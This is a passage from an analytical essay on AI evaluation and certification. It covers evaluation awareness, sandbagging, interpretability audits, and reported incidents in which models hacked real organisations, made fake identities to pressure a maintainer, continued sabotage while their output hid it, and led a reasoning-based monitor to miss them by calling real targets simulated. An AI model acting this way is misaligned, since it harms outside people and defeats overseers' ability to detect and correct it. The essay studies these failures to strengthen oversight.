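More runs would narrow the intervals, but which row to use depends on what the regulator wants to know. If the question is whether the model can do a week of software research by itself, finding the answer key is no evidence that it can. But marking the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the work honestly. If the regulator is more worried about a model getting round the controls on it, the cheating demonstrates the relevant skill. Excluding the cheating runs isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative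 long tasks, which explains the implausible upper figure of 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend assumes that Sol had not jumped ahead of it. The conclusion may well be right, but one would hire an independent examiner to check both that assumption and the developer's own figures.

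Another choice is how many tries to allow. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gives an average success rate of 59% on a set of ten long attack scenarios. The model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Both figures are correct. If the chance of success in one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

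$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The 88% figure is the better guide when an attacker can retry undetected, while the 10% figure is better for a harm that requires the model to succeed on the first attempt. The regulator should choose which figure to use before it sees the results, because otherwise everyone will argue for whichever one suits them.

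Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter testing and oversight. The law presumes a model has such capabilities when the computing power used to train it passes a set amount. This presumption is sensible because tests can miss capabilities, and it lets the regulator act without waiting for a test to find them.

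In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a more capable model is not always a riskier one. A model below the frontier may still help with a specific attack, and a very capable one may have good safeguards. He recommends adding a second trigger based on direct tests for harmful behaviour. To save money, only models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk uses would undergo the more rigorous safety tests. That is reasonable, but it makes an underpowered capability exam more harmful, because a model that scores too low may never undergo those tests.

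### How little a clean record rules out

Some questions are about rates, such as how often an agent with access to a company's files deletes something it shouldn't. Suppose that the agent fails with probability $p$ in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

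$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 122 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.4%. At that rate, an agent doing 10,000 jobs a day would fail about 240 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the examiner needs about three million clean runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price three million runs would cost about $504 million, dozens of times the value of the whole EU tender. Many tests are far cheaper, but those that resemble long, unsupervised work generally aren't. People who certify aircraft software face the same problem.

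The figure of 122 comes from a real exercise in July 2026, when AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The overall rate of 8% describes none of the seven models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models had no bad runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. By the formula above, nine clean runs rule out only failure rates higher than about 28%, so a certifier could not honestly have claimed much about any of those five models.

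The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. When one bad run makes the next more likely, the simple formula gives too much confidence. Failures can also be linked after release, because thousands of copies of a model share the same weights and may all go wrong for the same reason.

The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble use. Suppose that users put an agent in many kinds of situation, that a share $w_s$ of its jobs are of kind $s$, and that it fails in a fraction $p_s$ of those. Its failure rate in use is then

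$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_s w_s \, p_s$$

A test estimates the same sum, but it weights each situation by how often the examiner includes it rather than how often users encounter it. If the examiner leaves a situation out, more runs won't reveal how the agent behaves in it. Suppose one job in 1,000 is of a kind nobody thought to test, and the agent fails a tenth of those. These failures alone amount to one in 10,000 jobs, even if three million clean runs seemed to support an upper bound of one failure in a million. Attackers make this worse by seeking out situations in which the model fails. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it than in use.

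AISI's 8% figure comes from a test that was far from ordinary use. AISI gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, a combination the public does not get. It also misconfigured some runs, which made the task wrongly appear to have no solution within the rules. The figure therefore cannot be applied to released products, either as criticism or as reassurance.

Engineers in other fields often use theory to make up for limited testing. They can load a bridge in a few places and calculate how the rest will behave from what they know about steel. Testers of language models have no comparable theory for identifying the hard situations, so they can conclude less from each clean result. This seems to me the most concrete drawback of not understanding the mechanism.

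### A high score and a small effect

Making an exam resemble the real task is a particular problem in biology, because the harmful work is done in a laboratory and the exam is usually on a screen. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners do the laboratory work.

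In one study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%).

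The results were very different from what the trial's designers had assumed, which was a success rate of about 40% with AI and 19% without. A separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A written test leaves out most of these difficulties because an expert writes the questions and the model doesn't have to guide a beginner through practical work.

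The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The trial is a weak negative result, like a model's failure in an exam, though it probably rules out a very large effect for these users and models.

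The trial can't rule one out for later models. Two newer models came out before the eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A regulator who waits for such a trial before each decision will always be deciding about an older model. Written tests give results in time, but they measure the model's knowledge, and somebody still has to estimate how much of that knowledge a beginner could use. The gap between the test and the harm is smaller in hacking, where both take place on computers.

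### What a model does when nobody asked for it

Capability exams encourage a model to succeed at a set task, so they don't show how it tends to behave otherwise. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's models could get ahead by breaking a rule. GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on victims through software they rely on), but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

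When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. It might have attacked less often if the reply had been no.

The increase from Sol to Astra is also hard to interpret because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a less skilled model may have a better record only because its attempts fail. The arithmetic above also applies to the zero for GPT-5.5. If AISI had run that model 50 times, say, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, about the rate it observed for Sol.

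OpenAI said its alignment evaluations showed that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This finding and AISI's can both be correct, because the two organisations used different scenarios. But a certifier who had seen only one of the findings would have misjudged which model was safer in the other organisation's scenarios. AISI said the main limitation of its result was simulation awareness, since the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated.

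The finding is still useful because it shows that the behaviour is possible and gives OpenAI something specific to fix and AISI something specific to retest. AISI used earlier incidents to decide what to look for, and it acknowledged that how to spot kinds of failure no previous model has shown remains an open technical question. An examiner can test whether a new model repeats past incidents, but a clean result doesn't rule out other kinds of failure.

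### Where exams are strongest

Capability exams are most valuable when they find a capability. Before Astra's release, OpenAI found that the model could break out of a browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI said Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, which required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. OpenAI could decide that it had to restrict access to this skill without knowing which computations produced it.

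People outside the company can act on such results too. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reported. It also advised them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That advice is useful to a hospital or a bank whatever OpenAI does with its model, and withholding it until somebody could explain how the model works would have been a poor idea.

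A sceptic can reply that this covers only the models the exam catches. If a regulator requires safeguards when a model succeeds and otherwise allows its release, it is still relying on failures as evidence of safety, and it will let through any model that fails because the exam underestimates it.

The regulator can reduce this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. Once one model has shown a dangerous capability, the regulator could presume that later models of similar scale have it too, unless the developer shows otherwise. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. They form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. To make the argument well, a developer would have to show that the score had stopped rising as the budget increased, that someone had checked the transcripts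 for refusals and broken tools, and that the same set-up had brought out the capability in a model known to have it.

Weak elicitation would then count against the developer. A company that gave its examiner four days to test a model would have little evidence that the model lacked the capability, and would have to keep the safeguards on until it had more.

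## When a model can tell it is being tested

Claims about how a model tends to behave are harder to support than claims that it lacks a skill. The certifier wants to know what the model does when nobody is testing it, but most of the evidence comes from tests. If the model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. Clues might include an invented company name, a suspiciously tidy set of files, or a task that looks more like a puzzle than a job. The term covers only the recognition, not any change in behaviour that results. Even recognising every test would do no harm if the model behaved the same way in ordinary use.

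Recognising a test is different from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, for example by giving wrong answers to questions about pathogens that it could have answered correctly. A model would probably have to recognise a test before it could sandbag, but much of the worry about recognition is that a model will behave better than usual when tested.

A model can overfit to tests without recognising that it is being tested. Overfitting happens when training fits a model so closely to certain questions or scenarios that it does well on them and worse on everything else. New, private questions can expose overfitting, and further training on a task can sometimes recover a skill that a model was holding back. Neither check shows whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

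### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure a certifier depends on how much likelier a safe model is to pass than an unsafe one:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the certifier multiplies the odds that the model is safe by this ratio. Suppose the certifier starts 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that safe models always pass. If unsafe models pass 10% of the time, the ratio is 10, so the odds become 40 to 1 and confidence rises to about 98%. But if unsafe models usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the same result raises confidence only to about 82%.

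More tests may not help much. If an unsafe model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests, ten passes would raise confidence to about 92%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others that the same people built with the same tools. In the extreme case, nine out of ten unsafe models recognise all ten tests, and the certifier's confidence after ten passes is 82%, the same as after one. The 3/n bound on failure rates has the same weakness, since it tightens with every clean run even if the model behaves differently outside the test.

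Nobody knows the probability that an unsafe frontier model passes its tests, P(pass | unsafe). Measuring how often models recognise tests is one way to get some idea of it.

### Measuring recognition

Researchers can ask a model whether it is being tested, search its reasoning text for remarks about testing, or change the evidence it sees and check whether it behaves differently.

AISI used the first method in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It put four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, into 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside an AI company. AI graders and human reviewers checked the transcripts and found no case of a model starting sabotage. But all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to.

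By the calculation above, that makes the clean result weaker evidence but not worthless. A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and may not change its behaviour if it does. AISI said it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the test.

In a harder version of the test, AISI started each model partway through a task in which earlier work, supposedly its own, had already begun the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning text discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5 to 8%. Models may rarely be in this position in real work, so the percentages don't estimate how often sabotage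 would happen. But a model with a spotless record on the easier test can still continue sabotage that is already under way.

Whether a model can tell it is being tested also seems to depend on how the test is set up. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described similar research scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. A certifier therefore can't apply a recognition rate from one exercise to another model or set of scenarios.

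Reading a model's reasoning text avoids prompting it to consider whether it is being tested, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. The text can also be misleading, as Anthropic found when it investigated several incidents involving its models. The models were on the real internet, but two of them repeatedly described it as a simulation.

### Anthropic's July explanation and its September reversal

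Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most elaborate case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

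Anthropic said at the time that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been wrong about what environment they were in, arguably with good reason. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

On September 9 Anthropic withdrew that explanation, under which a certifier could have treated the incidents mainly as a fault in the test. After finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three in more depth, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now described two faults in the models themselves. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

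Much of the evidence came from comparing what Mythos 5 wrote with what it did. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in about 1% of cases, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest.

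Researchers then replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the evidence it saw. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with signs of a real system, compared with about 11% without them. It went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to continue.

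Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. An examiner who varied only the realism of the test would have missed the larger effect of these warnings.

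The research model's result also turned out to be less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

These experiments are limited because AI graders classified most of the outputs and an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original situation. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It also examined the models' internal activations, which weakly supported the new account. Even without the activation evidence, the results of editing the evidence shown to the models make the July explanation hard to sustain, at least for Mythos 5. If a sincere belief that nothing was real had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have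 changed the behaviour.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still describes the incidents mainly as a failure in the supply chain for evaluations, because one outside partner had built all four environments. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the supply-chain failure doesn't explain why the models kept going once they were online.

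### Why the checks before release missed it

Before the incidents came to light, Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) described Mythos 5's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

A gap in Anthropic's testing could explain this even without evaluation awareness. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A model could do well on everything Anthropic tried and still behave badly in that situation.

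A decision during training may also have contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without some early exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An outside auditor with the same scores could easily have approved the same choice.

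### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic then built new tests based on the incidents. In these tests, an AI auditor builds a simulated environment for the model and adapts it during the run, trying to bring out bad behaviour. The table gives the share of runs in which each model showed the behaviour the test was designed to detect.

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
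| Hacking exercise whose only solution is out of scope: at least one severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Ordinary technical work that requires crossing a boundary: an attempt to cross it | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The hacking exercise, which Anthropic ran 150 times, would have been a useful warning. Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in the exercise Opus 4.8 took a severely harmful action in 39% of runs, less than half Mythos 5's rate. Rankings also changed between tests. Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 27% of runs of the hacking exercise but tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs of the second test, more often than Mythos 5.

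The 31% and 33% for the newer models are not estimates of how often they would cause harm in use, because the auditor was actively looking for harmful behavior and Anthropic doesn't know how often users give models impossible tasks with unclear limits. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning also correctly described something about the situation as fake. Some of the supposedly human messages may have revealed the simulation, because an AI wrote them.

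The third test gives rare evidence about P(pass | unsafe). Anthropic also ran it on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. If runs are independent, such a model has less than a 1% chance of completing ten without an attack, so the test is good at catching that kind of unsafe model. But Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems, also scored 0%, so a certifier who relied on this test alone would have passed it.

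### AISI's incident, and two readings of it

Mythos 5 also took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted in its 122 runs of a cyber challenge that July. In the worst run, according to AISI, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic later called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

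In August AISI said it could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. A passage from its technical report, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, shows why. The agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently still concluded that the people working on the project were part of the exercise.

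AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the original test. According to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. When it misjudged whether its targets were real, it always erred towards calling them simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

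Anthropic replayed the transcript of the incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays. If a warning that it might harm real people appeared in the model's notes before the attack began, the rate fell to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit proof that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

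AISI, by contrast, found that editing the summary to say the target was a real person did not reduce the attack rate. The two organisations used different set-ups and may have worded their warnings differently, so both results could be right. But a company that wanted to rely on written warnings as a safeguard would draw opposite conclusions from the two reports.

Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why Anthropic's newer models start the same attack less often. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started it in 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI considers it unclear whether the lower rate reflects better alignment or this awareness, because the newer models mention being evaluated far more often in its own evaluations.

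The replays can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same low rate. Anthropic has some separate evidence that training can help. It continued training a copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 with more of the exercises about respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. This makes real improvement in the newer models more plausible. However, these scores also come from simulated tests, and the extra exercises could conceivably have taught the copy to behave well when a situation looks like an exercise.

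It is unclear whether awareness of being tested makes models behave better or worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was a simulation, which suggests they might behave better in the real world than in the test. AISI's concern implies that they might behave worse. Both effects may exist, since thinking "this target is fake" could make a model behave worse in a test, while thinking "somebody is checking my conduct" could make it behave better. If a developer reported a single rate of evaluation awareness that combined the two, a certifier wouldn't know whether to adjust the test results up or down.

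A certifier should adopt AISI's reading, because the applicant has to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to deployment, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more favourable answer. Anthropic may well be right that its newer models are better aligned. But AISI relies on Anthropic for access to models before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic has not explained why.

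METR has better terms for its review of Anthropic's own four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who may share confidential information. This should help METR check whether Anthropic overlooked or misread anything, but METR will still have to infer what a model recognised from its text and behaviour.

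### When the model says it was only a simulation

If a model takes a harmful action in a test and its reasoning describes the target as fake, the developer can argue that the result doesn't count. This argument has some merit. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and that unsafe models take the harmful action in 80% of tests. If safe models never take it, one such result proves that the model is unsafe. If safe models take it in 40% of tests because they correctly see that nobody will be hurt, the same result raises the chance only to 33%.

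But that is still a large increase, and the excuse depends on the model's own account of its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar but less pronounced problems in models from other companies. The Anthropic incidents support the recommendation, because the models described the real internet as a simulation and people outside the test bore the consequences. A model that behaves acceptably only when it correctly identifies its surroundings isn't safe to use where it might misidentify them.

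### More realistic tests

Testers can make tests harder to tell from real use, as Souly's scenarios apparently were. If a model can't tell the two apart, it can't behave well only in the tests. This gets harder to sustain as models improve and scenarios get longer, since every invented email or file is another chance to make a mistake that reveals the test.

Making tests realistic can also be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access partly to reproduce the conditions in which a capable attacker would work, and the agents used it to target real people. AISI will now run its capture-the-flag tests without internet access until it has stricter controls, Infobae reported. That is the right decision, but the lack of internet access may give a model another sign that it is being tested.

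Evaluators can also test a wider range of situations. Anthropic is adding tests with impossible tasks, several agents working together, and runs of thousands of steps, which should catch repeats of what went wrong in 2026. It is also training its models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewarding them for stopping. This may teach the right habit, but it makes a good score on an impossible-task test weaker evidence, because the model has practised for it. This is the overfitting problem again, and a certifier would need to know what was in the training data to judge how serious it is.

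### Watching models in use

The other main proposal is to rely less on tests before release and more on oversight afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for shifting the emphasis to staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. It notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use, after a 24-hour alignment review. The great advantage of monitoring is that the situations are real, whether or not the model recognises them as real.

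A monitor that reads a model's reasoning text can still miss harmful actions. Anthropic tested one of its AI-based monitoring systems on the transcripts of the July incidents. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the claim in the reasoning text that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning text, the rate rose to about 50%. But removing it in every case would not have worked either. The monitor probably caught the research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it was doing.

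Other safeguards did better. The filters that Anthropic uses to block hacking in some of its public models would have stopped all three incidents it examined in depth, and newer monitors that can halt a run also caught them reliably. Anthropic built those monitors to detect escapes from test environments, so their success doesn't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. A filter for hacking also might not help when a model oversteps its limits in ordinary technical work, as Mythos 5 often did in simulation.

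Finding an incident afterwards can also be slow. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some runs that had internet access, including the one behind the fourth incident. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found no other cases as serious as the four already known. Anthropic did not identify the January incident until August, and a certifier relying on its incident records during those seven months would have believed that nothing had happened.

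## What looking inside the model adds to an audit

A model's behaviour in a test and its own account of that behaviour can both mislead an examiner, as the incidents with Mythos 5 showed. An auditor who can see inside the model can also examine the computation that produced the behaviour. So far this evidence has been fairly useful for deciding what to investigate but poor for ruling out problems.

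### What each kind of access allows

In January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models mostly sent prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors needed more access than this, and distinguished several kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run sets of test questions; search for prompts that defeat the safeguards |
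| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Use those numbers to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the developer's own computers, without copying the weights | Read and change internal activity; train the model further |
| White-box | The weights | The same, with nothing to stop the auditor copying the model |
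| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, results of internal tests | Trace a problem to its source; choose tests the company has not run |

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. An auditor who can record activations can look for patterns that accompany, for example, false statements. An auditor who can also change them can remove such a pattern and see whether the false statements stop. Removing the pattern tells the auditor more than observing it does, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it.

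White-box access also gives the auditor gradients, which training software uses to adjust the weights. An auditor can use them to find changes to a prompt that make a failure more likely. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Auditors without this access can still develop attacks on open models and try them on closed ones. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

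Further training can reveal capabilities that a model's safeguards suppress. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor who repeats this learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a customer with a product that allows fine-tuning. A skill that appears after a handful of examples was presumably already in the model, while one that takes thousands may have been taught by the auditor.

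The paper's most ambitious claim is that looking inside a model could help show that a failure is absent. Testing a finite number of prompts can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that it doesn't. Someone who understood the model's computations could predict its behaviour for whole classes of input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers in this way.

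The logic is sound, but an auditor will rarely be able to use it. A capable model that has read a user's political remarks will almost certainly represent them somewhere, if only to follow the conversation. The auditor then has to show that the model doesn't misuse this information, which is much harder. A classifier that fails to find the information might also just be poorly built. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that scaling up thorough analysis of a model's computations was an open problem.

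*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, works whatever is inside the model, and carries less risk of leaks. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which looks too strong now that models can recognise tests. But it treats black-box access as a minimum and discusses when an auditor needs more, which is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say.

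Practice has changed more slowly than the proposals. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described the peak of current practice as their lowest assurance level, at which the auditor works mainly through an API. The AEF-1 standard for evaluators covers access to systems, data and documentation, but according to Bodkin and colleagues it does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. If they keep this commitment, what auditors can learn from looking inside a model will matter more than whether they are allowed to look.

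### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation number usually has no clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to separate this mixture into candidate features. The basic version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. For each token this gives a list of numbers, $h$.
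2. Convert $h$ into a much longer list, $f$, whose entries are the features. Then try to rebuild $h$ from $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

3. Adjust the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

4. For each feature, collect the passages that activate it most. A person or another model reads them and writes a label, such as "legal disclaimers".

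ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In step 3, the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training therefore favours a short list of active features for each token, which people can read more easily than thousands of mixed numbers.

Nothing in this procedure favors features that match concepts an auditor cares about. The label in step 4 is a guess based on examples. Someone might label a feature "deceiving the user" when the example passages all come from novels about swindlers and the feature is responding to the genre.

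To validate the label, an auditor could first test the feature on new passages, including near misses such as an honest mistake, an honest article about fraud, and a lie told by a character in a story. The feature should respond to deception of the user but not to the near misses. Next, the auditor could strengthen and weaken the feature while the model works. Deception should increase and decrease with the feature, other abilities should stay much the same, and an equally large change to a random feature should not have the same effect. The best check is to use a model in which somebody else has planted a deceptive habit, because then the right answer is known.

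Even if a feature passed all of these checks, an auditor could not certify a model as honest just because the feature was inactive. The autoencoder never rebuilds $h$ perfectly, and the deception might be in the part it misses. The deception might also be spread over several features with harmless labels, or occur at a layer that nobody examined. Capability exams have the same limit, since failing to elicit a capability does not show that the model lacks it.

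### A planted objective, and who found it

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of whether auditors could find a hidden objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it learned to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective from anyone who asked.

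*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the model's hidden objective. They had its weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompting tricks, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model.

This is good evidence that an audit with generous access can work, but weaker evidence for interpretability than people sometimes assume. The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Being able to search that data for documents about reward models makes the job much easier, whether or not a team analyzes the activations. Only one team was restricted to queries, so skill or luck could also explain the difference.

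### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. So Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools using an AI investigator, which they could run repeatedly on many models.

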